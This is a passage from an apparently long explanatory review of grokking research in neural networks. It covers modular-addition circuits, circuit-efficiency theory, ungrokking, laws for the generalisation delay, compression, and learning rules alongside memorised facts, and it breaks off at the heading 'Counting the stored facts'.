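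3. In cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrink sharply and the test loss suddenly drops. Weight decay is removing the memorised answers, because the circuit does the same job with smaller weights.

The visible jump in test accuracy therefore comes after the generalising circuit has formed. Until cleanup, what remains of the memorising circuit still affects the logits for unseen pairs. Suppose that, for one unseen pair, the generalising circuit gives the right answer a logit of 3 and every other answer −0.5, but leftover memorisation adds 4 to one of the wrong answers. That answer then has a logit of 3.5, so the model chooses it over the right one until the leftover memorisation shrinks enough.

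These measures are more useful for explaining a jump than for predicting one. Nanda and colleagues took the main frequencies from the finished network, and they say they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen. They suggest a version of excluded loss that tries all 56 possible frequencies in turn, so it doesn't require the final network, but it still applies only to this kind of task.

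Other work finds internal changes before test accuracy rises. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) repeated Power and colleagues' set-up and measured how tightly the network's representations of the inputs clustered by answer. The clustering began while the network still failed on new examples. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the parts of the circuit tend to form at different times, with the output weights visibly organised before the representations of the input numbers settle.

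### How general the three phases are

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process differently, into memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. In the later stages, weight decay prunes leftover noise and refines the frequencies. Both accounts put memorisation first and give weight decay a central role, so the boundaries between stages may depend partly on how each account describes the process.

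The role of weight decay is harder to reconcile with the first experiment. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, whereas Power and colleagues' division run used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that sudden training instabilities, known as slingshots, can act as a hidden restraint. This is plausible because their own two-layer networks often had slingshots, and Power and colleagues also used two layers. But many of the one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so slingshots are at most one possible cause of grokking.

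*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that grokking doesn't require memorisation. It uses a linear network on a noisy task, where memorising the training examples is impossible. The network's training error still plateaus, with the test error well above it, until both fall abruptly. This suggests that sudden late improvement can have several causes. It isn't a direct counterexample to the three phases, though, because the network never fits its training data almost perfectly before the drop, which is part of what defines grokking in modular addition.

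### A clock or a pizza

The next dispute is about how the network combines the two inputs. The clock procedure has to multiply cosines and sines, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, thought this might be difficult without working attention. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed so that every position received the same amount of information.

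The networks with fixed attention appeared to use another procedure, which Zhong and colleagues named after a pizza because it works inside the circle instead of on its edge. It starts with the same circle of numbers but takes the midpoint between the two inputs. Modulo 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 and the midpoint of 0 and 1 lie on opposite sides of the centre, on the same line through it. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on that line, and every other sum has its own line. The network can identify the sum from the line using only averages and absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

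The score for a possible answer c is

|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor makes the network less confident when the two inputs are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where the lines meet. At frequency 1, the right answer to 4 + 4 modulo 7 scores 1, but the right answer to 2 + 6 scores only 0.22. At frequency 2, the numbers are in a different order around the circle, and the right answer to 2 + 6 scores 0.90. So the pizza needs several frequencies for accuracy as well as for confidence. When Zhong and colleagues left one of their pizza networks with a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

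Zhong and colleagues had good evidence that the outputs of this network followed the pizza formula. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. They also varied the strength of attention between fixed and ordinary, and found a sharp transition from pizza to clock. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they checked one step, in which a layer of neurons doubles the frequency, by running that layer on every possible input. This check shows what the layer computes but doesn't explain how the neurons compute it.

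Some networks seemed to use neither procedure. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and about 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, represented the numbers as clear circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. Their test for circles was strict and many of the networks had weakened attention, so the 34% is not an estimate for standard transformers. But the results show that we can't tell from a perfect score which procedure a network has learned.

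### One procedure after all?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the clock and the pizza are really different. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, grouped each network's neurons by frequency, and examined the signals each group received for all possible pairs of inputs.

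In the clock network, the pairs filled a disc, as they do when a network averages two points. If the network had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would have landed on the same point of a circle. The pizza network produced an almost identical disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

In networks that receive the two inputs side by side instead of adding them together, the pairs formed a torus rather than a disc. A torus is the surface of a ring doughnut, and it keeps the two angles separate. The disc is a flattened version of it.

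This is strong evidence against the original description of the clock's second step. It does less to explain why Zhong and colleagues' output measurements differed so clearly between the two kinds of network, since networks can represent pairs in the same way and still process them differently afterwards. The ablations still show which frequencies the network needs and that cosine scores reproduce its answers, because both findings hold even if the network averages points first.

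*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a more general description that covers both procedures. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10.

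A network can narrow down a sum in a similar way. In the table of scores for 3 + 5, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2. Frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, and frequency 3 to 1, 3 and 6. Only 1 is in all three groups. Each group contains numbers that are close together on one of the circles, and McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets. They don't correspond to exact remainders, because 7 is a prime number.

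They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, for both prime and composite moduli. The description may fit so many networks partly because it leaves out how each one computes its groups. It can cover both the clock and pizza algorithms, but it doesn't show which steps a particular network performs.

The same question arose for permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. McCracken and colleagues recount that one team extended the rotation procedure to networks trained on permutations, but that another studied such networks under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets, which are sets of related permutations. Power and colleagues' early plots fit the second account, since the output weights for permutations of five objects clustered into cosets.

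### Why training finds circles

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training will not necessarily find a procedure just because it is a good solution. The paper tries to derive the circles from the statistics of the training data, without assuming that frequencies are important. How the circles arise was still a research question in October 2026, which shows how much harder it is to explain the circuit's origin than to describe the circuit.

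He and colleagues have a partial answer for a two-layer network. They trained 512 neurons on addition modulo 23 and found that each neuron settled on one frequency. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. He and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of training, that the frequency that starts out strongest and with its input and output weights best aligned grows fastest, until it dominates the neuron. This also suggests why Nanda and colleagues found different frequencies when they changed the random starting weights.

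A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread offsets, so most of their errors cancel when the network adds up their outputs, much as in a majority vote. He and colleagues mainly trained on the complete table because this made training more stable. Their proof therefore explains how frequencies form, but not how a network that has only part of the table stops relying on memorised answers.

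### In what sense the circuit is compact

The circuit has a compact description. The network in the ablation experiments produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 pairs, or more than 1.4 million numbers, and a sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variation in them. Memorisation requires a separate entry for each of the 3,830 training pairs.

The description also grows slowly as the table gets larger. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer will beat every other by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

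m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113. For a modulus of 12,769, which is 113 squared, ten are enough, although the table has nearly 13,000 times as many cells. In their experiments, the number of frequencies that networks learned also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

The number of frequencies a network learns depends on its design. McCracken and colleagues note that a network with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of its inputs learns every possible frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. Adding a layer or a trainable representation sharply reduces that number.

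The circuit involves most of the network's neurons, so it is not a "compact module" in the sense of a small, separate part. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed one of the five frequencies. They also tried a penalty that pushes individual weights to exactly zero, which should favour circuits with few connections, but the network never grokked. They suspect that the rotation procedure requires the work to be spread over many neurons.

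The network still needs data to learn a compact rule. It has to learn a position on every circle for each of its 113 symbols, and it can learn a symbol's positions only from equations that contain that symbol. In 3,830 training pairs, each symbol appears as an input about 68 times.

Grokking requires much less training data when many questions are built from a few symbols. Nanda and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer to add ordinary five-digit numbers, written digit by digit. There are about ten billion possible pairs, and the network grokked after training on only 700. Those 700 sums contain 7,000 input digits, so each of the ten digits appears about 700 times.

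## Why generalisation comes late, and how much data it needs

The five-digit sums show that the number of possible questions does not determine how many examples a network needs. Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind attribute the number needed to circuit efficiency, which also explains why a network keeps changing after it answers every training question correctly.

### Why training goes on after the answers are right

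After accuracy has reached 100%, a network can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident. Suppose a network trained on the modulo-7 table gives the right answer a logit of 5 and each of the other six a logit of 0. The right answer has a probability of 96%, and the loss is 0.040. Raising the logit to 10 leaves the accuracy unchanged but cuts the loss to 0.0003. Weight decay pushes the logits back down, and the network settles where the two pressures balance.

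When two circuits both answer the training questions, this balance favours the more efficient one. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other, without changing any training answer.

Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions together are enough for grokking:

1. The network can form both a memorising and a generalising circuit.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
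3. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn.

The network memorises the training data first because that is quicker. As the generalising circuit forms, training shifts weight from the memorising circuit to it, and test accuracy rises.

To check this reasoning, Varma and colleagues built a simulation from two fixed lookup tables. One table has the right answers for both the training and the test questions. The other has the right answers for the training questions and confident wrong ones for the test questions. Training changes only the strength of each table:

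logits = w_G · (generalising table) + w_M · (memorising table)

They controlled the speed of learning by writing each strength as a product of two numbers. Each number grows at a rate that depends on the other, so a table with a very small starting value gains strength slowly. With all three conditions met, the test loss fell long after the training loss, as in grokking. When they made the generalising table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

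The simulation shows that the reasoning is consistent, but it assumes that the two circuits already exist, whereas a real network has to form them. Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition provides evidence that real networks meet the first and third conditions. They found a generalising circuit and observed it growing after the network had memorised its training data. Testing the second condition required new experiments.

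### The cost of one more example

To see why a rule should be more efficient than memorisation, suppose we train one network on a set of examples and another on the same set plus one more. On average, the second network can't be more efficient than the first. If it were, its weights would also have been the better solution for the smaller set, and training on that set should have found them.

Adding a training example may not require larger weights. If the network trained on the smaller set already predicts the new example correctly, the same weights fit both sets. This is true of a generalising circuit but almost never of a memorising one, which needs larger weights to store the new answer.

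As an invented example, suppose a memorising circuit needs one unit of squared weight for each stored answer, while a circuit that adds needs 1,000 units for any number of answers. Memorising then needs half as much squared weight as adding with 500 examples, and three times as much with 3,000. The critical data size is 1,000 examples, where both circuits need the same amount. In a real network, the squared weight needed for memorising doesn't have to rise in a straight line, as long as it keeps rising with the number of examples.

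Varma and colleagues measured how large the weights must be to memorise and to generalise, using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. They trained others on large sets of correct answers and checked that the rotation circuit produced more than 95% of the size of the logits. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit, while the generalising networks needed weights of the same size throughout.

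The efficiency of both kinds of network varied considerably with the random starting weights. Some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones, so the critical size differs between runs. Varma and colleagues suggest that the frequencies a network uses may affect how efficient its rotation circuit is.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. If we continue training a grokked network on a dataset smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution and should take over. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

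The networks were trained on the whole modulo-113 table, then on only a small part of it. When that part was large enough, they still answered the other cells correctly. Below a certain size, accuracy on those cells dropped sharply to near zero, although the networks had earlier trained on all of them. Changing the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on the size at which accuracy dropped. The theory had predicted this too, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both the memorising and generalising circuits without changing which penalty is smaller. The same pattern appeared in several other tasks.

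Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples. This makes ungrokking the best evidence for the theory, which predicted the effect, its sharpness and its independence from the strength of weight decay before anyone had observed them.

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues call the result semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late but only part of the way. It reached 83% in the run they show.

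The evidence for semi-grokking is weaker. The theory allows for it but doesn't require it, since training could also settle on one circuit alone. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks on training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly ended in semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully. The researchers guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training.

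Those runs also show how little data a network needs to learn the rule, given enough training time. Varma and colleagues chose sizes somewhat above their estimate of the critical size, so the estimate must be below about 1,500 examples, or 12% of the table. Nanda and colleagues used 30% of the same table. A network trained on an amount between these two should eventually learn the rule, but an experimenter might stop the run long before it does.

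### How the delay grows as data shrinks

Power and colleagues measured how training time depends on the amount of data, using a table of permutations of five objects. Near the smallest training sets that still led to generalisation, removing 1% of the data raised the median training time by 40 to 50%. Varma and colleagues describe the rise as faster than exponential and say they can't explain it.

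Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, looked for a formula that covers a wider range of settings. He trained multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without attention, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The sweep covered 384 combinations of settings and gave this fit:

T ∝ H^−0.27 · D^−2.04 · η^−0.50 · λ^−0.64

T is the number of training steps until test accuracy passes 95%, H is the width of the network, η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and D is the fraction of the table used for training. Doubling D makes the network generalise in about a quarter as many steps.

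The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T, or 82% when it also includes interactions between the settings. It is based on 297 of the 384 runs. Of the rest, 28 broke down during training and 59 had not generalised after 150,000 steps. Leaving out the slowest runs may make the effects look smaller than they are, but each effect had the same direction in a separate analysis that included them.

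Kataria concludes that data matters far more than network size. The exponents support this, but they don't show how much each setting changed the time in practice, because he varied some settings much more than others. The last column below combines each exponent with the range he tested.

| Setting | Range tested | Exponent | Speed-up across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the table | 30% to 97% | −2.04 | 11 times |
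| Weight decay | 0.1 to 3.0 | −0.64 | 9 times |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | −0.50 | 5 times |
| Width | 128 to 512 | −0.27 | 1.5 times |

Weight decay therefore had nearly as much influence as data. The small effect of width may also be specific to these networks, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports that in small transformers the time to generalise fell roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

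Kataria's formula understates how steeply the time rises for very small training sets. It implies that cutting the training set from 30% of the table to 29% would add about 7% to the time, whereas Power and colleagues found an increase of 40 to 50% for a similar step. The tasks and networks differ, but the discrepancy is more likely due to Kataria's smallest share being 30%, well above the critical size that Varma and colleagues estimated for the same addition table. A power law fitted between 30% and 97% can't capture a steep rise that begins below 30%.

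He also proposes a boundary at a weight decay of about 1.0, below which memorised answers are stable and the network doesn't generalise. His own runs fit this poorly, since many of those with a weight decay of 0.1 generalised, though fewer than 60% did. The ungrokking experiments also suggest that weaker weight decay leads to the same result more slowly, so the runs that failed may just have needed more than 150,000 steps.

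Kataria's two tables are similar in size, so it is harder to tell whether the share of the table used for training or the number of examples matters more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* allows a rough comparison because it always trains on half of the table but varies the modulus. Going from modulo 97 to modulo 139 doubles the number of training examples but, by the paper's fitted formula, cuts the number of passes needed by only about 15%. Doubling the share in Kataria's experiments saved far more. A larger modulus also gives the network more symbols to learn, so extra examples that come with a larger problem help much less than extra examples of the same problem.

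All these measurements treat examples of the same table as interchangeable, and leave open whether the mix of examples matters more than the amount.

### Large starting weights, lazy learning and rounding errors

Circuit efficiency explains which solution the network ends up using, but not why the generalising circuit forms slowly, which Varma and colleagues list as an open question. Several rival theories focus on that delay.

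In *Omnigrok* (2023), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute late generalisation to large starting weights. By Varma and colleagues' summary, a network that starts with very large weights memorises quickly, and weight decay then takes a long time to shrink the weights to the range in which the network generalises. Large starting weights produced grokking even on tasks other than arithmetic. Varma and colleagues accept this result. In their theory, large starting weights are one way to make the generalising circuit slow to learn, but they expect the slowness in modular arithmetic to have another cause.

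Kataria's measurements support part of the *Omnigrok* account. He tracked the weights in 20 runs. In all 14 runs with a substantial delay between memorisation and generalisation, the overall size of the weights fell during that delay, typically to 42% of its earlier value. The speed at which the weights shrank predicted how long the network would take to generalise, but their size at memorisation didn't. With only 14 runs, this is suggestive at best.

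Kumar and colleagues (2024) propose another theory, that grokking happens when a network first fits its training data through lazy learning and only later learns useful features through rich learning. In lazy learning, the network barely changes the random features it started with and fits the data by recombining them. In rich learning, it changes the features themselves, for example by arranging numbers in a circle. According to *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, they showed that the delay can depend on the scale of the network's outputs, how well its starting features suit the task, and the amount of data. Their theory could explain the slow learning that Varma and colleagues take as given, so the two theories are compatible.

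Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose a more technical explanation, based on how computers round numbers when calculating the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. On the modulo-7 table, once the right answer's logit is 20 higher than all the others, the wrong answers have a combined probability of about one in 80 million. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number that small to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss on that example is exactly zero and the example contributes little or nothing more to training. A network that has memorised its data with great confidence could get stuck in this way. Weight decay would help by keeping the logits small.

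### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, try to calculate the delay from the weights. With a learning rate η and weight decay λ, each training step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ before the loss changes them further. If nothing else happened, they would shrink exponentially. Truong and colleagues argue that the delay is the time this shrinking takes to get from the large weights of memorisation to the smaller weights of the rule:

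delay ∝ (1/γ) · log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

Here θ_mem is the weights when the network has just memorised its data, θ_post is the weights after it has grokked, and γ is the rate at which the weights shrink. This rate is ηλ for plain gradient descent and at least ηλ for AdamW, the training method used in most grokking experiments.

In the experiments, the ratio of the squared weights was between 7.5 and 28.5, so its logarithm was between 2.0 and 3.4. With ηλ at 0.001, this gives a delay of about 2,000 to 3,400 steps, times a constant that the law doesn't specify.

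Truong and colleagues tested the law on 293 runs. As it predicts, the delay was close to inversely proportional to weight decay and to the learning rate. In a task where the weights ended up larger than they had been at memorisation, all 15 networks generalised without a delay. Plain gradient descent never produced grokking at settings where AdamW reliably did. They attribute this to plain gradient descent being unable to memorise the data under such strong weight decay. When they used the law at the moment of memorisation to predict the delay, their predictions were off by 34.6% on average.

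The law fits other groups' results less well. Kataria's exponents for weight decay and the learning rate are −0.64 and −0.50, while the law would give −1 for both. However, his formula covers the whole time to generalisation, not just the delay after memorisation that the law describes.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026) report a harder case in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*. They trained 30 one-layer transformers on 30% of the modulo-97 addition table, also with ηλ at 0.001, and varied only the random seed. The 29 networks that grokked all memorised the training data within 250 steps, but reached 95% test accuracy anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. For the law to explain this threefold range, the logarithm of the weight ratio would also have to vary threefold. If the ratio were 7.5 in the fastest run, it would have to be over 400 in the slowest, far outside the range that Truong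 and colleagues observed. Much of the difference probably comes from some other part of the process, perhaps the time it takes to find good frequencies.

We also can't use the law to predict how many examples a network needs, because the size of the training set affects the delay only through the size of the weights.

### A race between memorising and generalising

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats the delay as the result of a difference in speed between memorising and generalising. It measures how many passes through the data a small transformer needs to generalise from half of a modular division table, and how many the same transformer needs to memorise an equal number of random answers. If memorising is faster, the network should memorise first and generalise late.

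The transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight, so memorising half of the modulo-97 table would take about 39,000 weights. Small networks somewhat above this size still generalised without a delay, so the capacity to memorise does not by itself produce grokking.

As the networks grew, memorisation time fell faster than generalisation time. Above a certain size, the networks memorised faster than they generalised, and consistent grokking began at roughly that size. Across ten moduli, the predicted and observed sizes at which grokking began were closely correlated (rank correlation 0.988), but the observed sizes were about 32% smaller. This gap changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating for each set-up.

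The same reasoning explains why a delay can disappear with more data. Half of a larger table takes longer to memorise. The fitted formulas implied that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would grok consistently, because some runs would learn the rule before memorising the training data. In the experiments, consistent grokking became rarer as the modulus rose. It still occurred at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199.

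In this account, as in Varma and colleagues', speed and efficiency are separate. A network trained on far more data than the critical size may learn the rule so quickly, compared with memorising, that nobody sees grokking.

### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their theory, because Power and colleagues had already seen grokking without weight decay. They suggest, but don't directly test, that ordinary gradient descent also favours efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this effect. That would explain why weaker weight decay usually delays grokking but doesn't prevent it.

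Mehendale and Chopra found that weight decay hardly matters in a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained on 35% of the modulo-97 addition table. The network reached 95% test accuracy after about 12,700 steps without weight decay and about 13,400 steps with a weight decay of 0.1.

This experiment is a limited test of the theory for two reasons. The delay was short. At step 8,000 the network had 98% of the training answers right and less than 5% of the test answers, and it had generalised fewer than 5,000 steps later. More importantly, its loss was the squared difference between each output and a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so raising an output beyond its target doesn't reduce the loss. Circuit efficiency depends on a conflict between pressure for ever larger logits and pressure for smaller weights, and that conflict doesn't arise with this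 loss.

Rounding errors in the softmax can't have caused this delay, because the squared loss doesn't use a softmax. When Mehendale and Chopra trained the network with the usual prediction loss instead, stronger weight decay did cut the time to generalise, from 10,100 steps to 2,300. They tested a stronger range of weight decay with this loss, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but both fit the idea that how much a network needs weight decay depends partly on its loss. No single cause seems to explain every case of delayed generalisation.

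### Whether compactness causes generalisation

If training favours efficient circuits, a network might generalise because it becomes more compact. Researchers had often noticed that the weights of a grokking network become simpler around the time test accuracy rises. They usually measured this simplicity by effective rank. A weight matrix acts on its input along several independent directions, some more strongly than others, and effective rank is roughly the number of directions that have a substantial effect. A matrix with four equally strong directions has an effective rank of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the total strength and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

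Among Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the effective rank of one set of weights fell by about 60% in those that grokked and by only 15 to 23% in those that memorised without generalising. These figures exclude the first 4,000 steps, when weight decay removes the random starting weights and lowers the rank in every network. The rank fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, whether that happened early or late in training.

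Compression in these networks is better described as part of the transition than by their conclusion that it follows grokking. It began about 1,900 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, when the networks already got around a third of the test answers right. About 37% of it took place before the 95% mark, and it continued after accuracy had finished rising.

Timing alone can't establish a cause, so Mehendale and Chopra also forced the weights to have a low rank from the start. They wrote a matrix as the product of two narrower ones, which limits how many directions it can use. Splitting a matrix this way changes training even without a limit, so they compared each result with a control that had the same two-part structure but the full 128 directions. They trained five networks in each condition.

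| Directions allowed | Weights into the middle layer: grokked | Mean step | Weights that represent the numbers: grokked | Mean step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The mean steps cover only the networks that grokked. The finished circuit needs about 13 directions in the weights into the middle layer and 8 in the weights that represent the numbers, so most of these limits left enough room for it. Even so, the limits mostly delayed grokking or prevented it within the training time. The results for the weights that represent the numbers are erratic. Four of the five networks grokked with a limit of 24 directions, somewhat earlier than the control, but only one did with the looser limit of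 32. With five networks per condition, some of this is probably chance, but the table gives no evidence that low rank reliably makes networks generalise earlier.

In the multilayer perceptron, the two-part structure alone made grokking seven to eight times faster. Without the control, anyone comparing the low-rank networks with the original design would have credited this gain to the low rank.

These experiments don't refute circuit efficiency, which concerns the size of the weights, not the number of directions. A limit imposed at the start also restricts the paths by which a network can reach a good solution, even if the solution would fit within the limit. Such a limit provides only weak evidence about what happens when training itself gradually favours a more efficient circuit.

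The multilayer perceptron gives a clearer reason to separate compactness from generalisation. When trained with the squared loss, it got every test answer right while its outputs still depended on 122 to 127 of its 128 directions. Its effective rank fell by about 10% much later, and fell further without weight decay than with it. A network can therefore follow a rule with a short formula without having compact weights.

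*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) also finds that much of the compression happens after grokking. Truong, a co-author of the norm-separation law, tracked the effective rank of the weights that represent the numbers. In one multilayer perceptron, it was about 48 when the network grokked and about 12 after much longer training. The rank took at least 10,000 steps after grokking to settle. This contradicts an earlier report by Yunis and colleagues that low rank and generalisation appear at the same time.

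The length of the lag depends on the network's design. In Truong's basic transformer, 87% of the compression had happened by the time the network grokked. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, reduced that share to 25%. Mehendale and Chopra, by contrast, found that most compression came after the 95% mark, but they studied different weights and left out the early loss of random starting weights, which may make up much of Truong's 87%.

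Constraining a network's weights from the start of training may not help it learn compact reasoning, because the circuit may need more capacity while it forms than it uses once it is finished.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

In modular addition, memorised answers become redundant once the network has learned the rule, so weight decay can remove them. But many real tasks have exceptions that no rule covers. The past tense of "jump" follows a rule, but a learner has to memorise that the past tense of "go" is "went".

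*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies such a mixture in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a list of d random numbers. A hidden rule labels an input +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of its numbers, with fixed weights. A share ε of the training examples are "facts", whose labels come from a coin toss instead. The learner isn't told which examples are facts, and it has to both apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random label of every fact.

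A linear model, which can only add up weighted inputs, can't both learn the rule and memorise the facts. If it learns the rule exactly, it gets about half of the facts wrong, because their labels are random. Farné and colleagues also analysed kernel methods, which are equivalent to extremely wide networks whose first layer stays random. These have enough capacity to fit the rule with one part of their response and store the facts with another.

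How well this works depends on the balance between the two parts. Call the strength of the linear part μ₁, which learns the rule, and the strength of the nonlinear part μ⋆, which stores the facts. For a squared loss, the best balance is

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

If 10% of the examples are facts, the best ratio is 1.03, so the two parts should be about equally strong. At 20% it falls to 0.83, because there are more facts to store. At the best ratio, the method recalls every fact and applies the rule as well as any kernel method with this loss can. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples for each input number, it gets 20.8% of new cases wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. If the linear part is too strong, the method needs a penalty on its weights to learn the rule well, and the penalty stops it from recalling some of the facts.

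The exceptions increase the amount of data needed to learn the rule. When 10% of a large training set is facts, the error on new cases is about 0.31/√α, where α is the number of examples divided by d. That is 3.1% when α is 100 and about 1.5% when α is 400, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The best possible method would need only twice as much. Farné and colleagues proved the slower rate for the squared loss and found numerical evidence of it for another common loss. They don't know whether any network can store the facts and still learn the rule at the faster rate.

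The theory describes the solution at the end of training, so it can't explain a delay in generalisation. It also assumes that the network's first layer is fixed. A further experiment tested deeper networks that learned their own features, using photographs in which cats and dogs had consistent labels and cars had random ones. These networks still recalled the random labels, and they generalised better than the kernel methods.

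This result is relevant to Karpathy's proposal to strip facts out of a model to leave a reasoning core. In the rules-and-facts model, a learner with spare capacity can still find the rule while storing facts, though the facts may raise the number of examples it needs.

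## Whether the amount or the mix of data decides, tested on chains of facts

A sum modulo 97 takes one step and requires no knowledge of the world. To say when Barack Obama's wife was born, a model has to combine two facts that it may have learned separately: his wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests whether transformers can learn to answer artificial versions of such questions without writing out the intermediate step. Its experiments also separate two meanings of "more data": more facts, or more examples of how the same facts combine.

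### Single facts and two-step facts

Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities, which stand for things like people and dates, and 200 relations, such as "wife" and "born in". Each entity has 20 facts that link it to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts in total. Two facts form a chain if the second begins with the entity that ends the first. For example, "Barack, wife, Michelle" and "Michelle, born in, 1964" give the two-step fact "Barack, wife, born in, 1964". The entity in the middle, here Michelle, is called the bridge.

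The training set contained all 40,000 single facts, but its two-step facts combined only 38,000 of them. The other 2,000, the unchained facts, appeared only on their own. In the in-distribution test, the network had to combine pairs of the 38,000 that were not combined in the training set. In the out-of-distribution test, it had to combine two unchained facts.

The main quantity in these experiments is the ratio

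φ = two-step facts in training / single facts used to make them

At a ratio of 7.2, the training set has 273,600 two-step facts. After about 14,000 training steps, an eight-layer transformer answered over 99% of them correctly, but its accuracy on the in-distribution test had reached at most 9.2%. In-distribution accuracy came close to 100% only after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many. On the out-of-distribution test, the transformer showed no sign of success even after 2 million steps.

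### More combinations or more facts

Raising the ratio made the network generalise sooner. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% on the in-distribution test before it had finished fitting the training data, so the delay that defines grokking disappeared.

Wang and colleagues then kept the ratio at 9 and increased the number of entities, which increased single and two-step facts in the same proportion. The network needed about the same number of passes through the data, whatever the size of the dataset. Since each pass through a larger set takes more steps, the additional data only made training longer, and it didn't help with unchained facts either.

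Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters and its size does not, and they present this as a correction to the idea of a critical data size. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Varma and colleagues varied the number of examples of one fixed task. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, new entities bring new facts to store, so the task grows with the data. Similarly, in modular arithmetic, a larger modulus supplied more examples but hardly shortened training.

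Raising the ratio also increases the share of possible chains covered in training, so it changes more than the mix. Each single fact can start 20 chains, so about 722,000 two-step facts are possible without using an unchained one. A ratio of 7.2 covers 38% of them and a ratio of 18 covers 95%, so raising the ratio in this design has the same effect as revealing more cells of an addition table. An experimenter could separate the mix from coverage by giving each entity 40 facts, so that a ratio of 7.2 would cover only 19% of the possible chains.

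The evidence that the amount of data matters is mixed. More data helped when it showed the same facts in more combinations, but not when it added new facts with the same number of combinations per fact.

### Counting the stored facts

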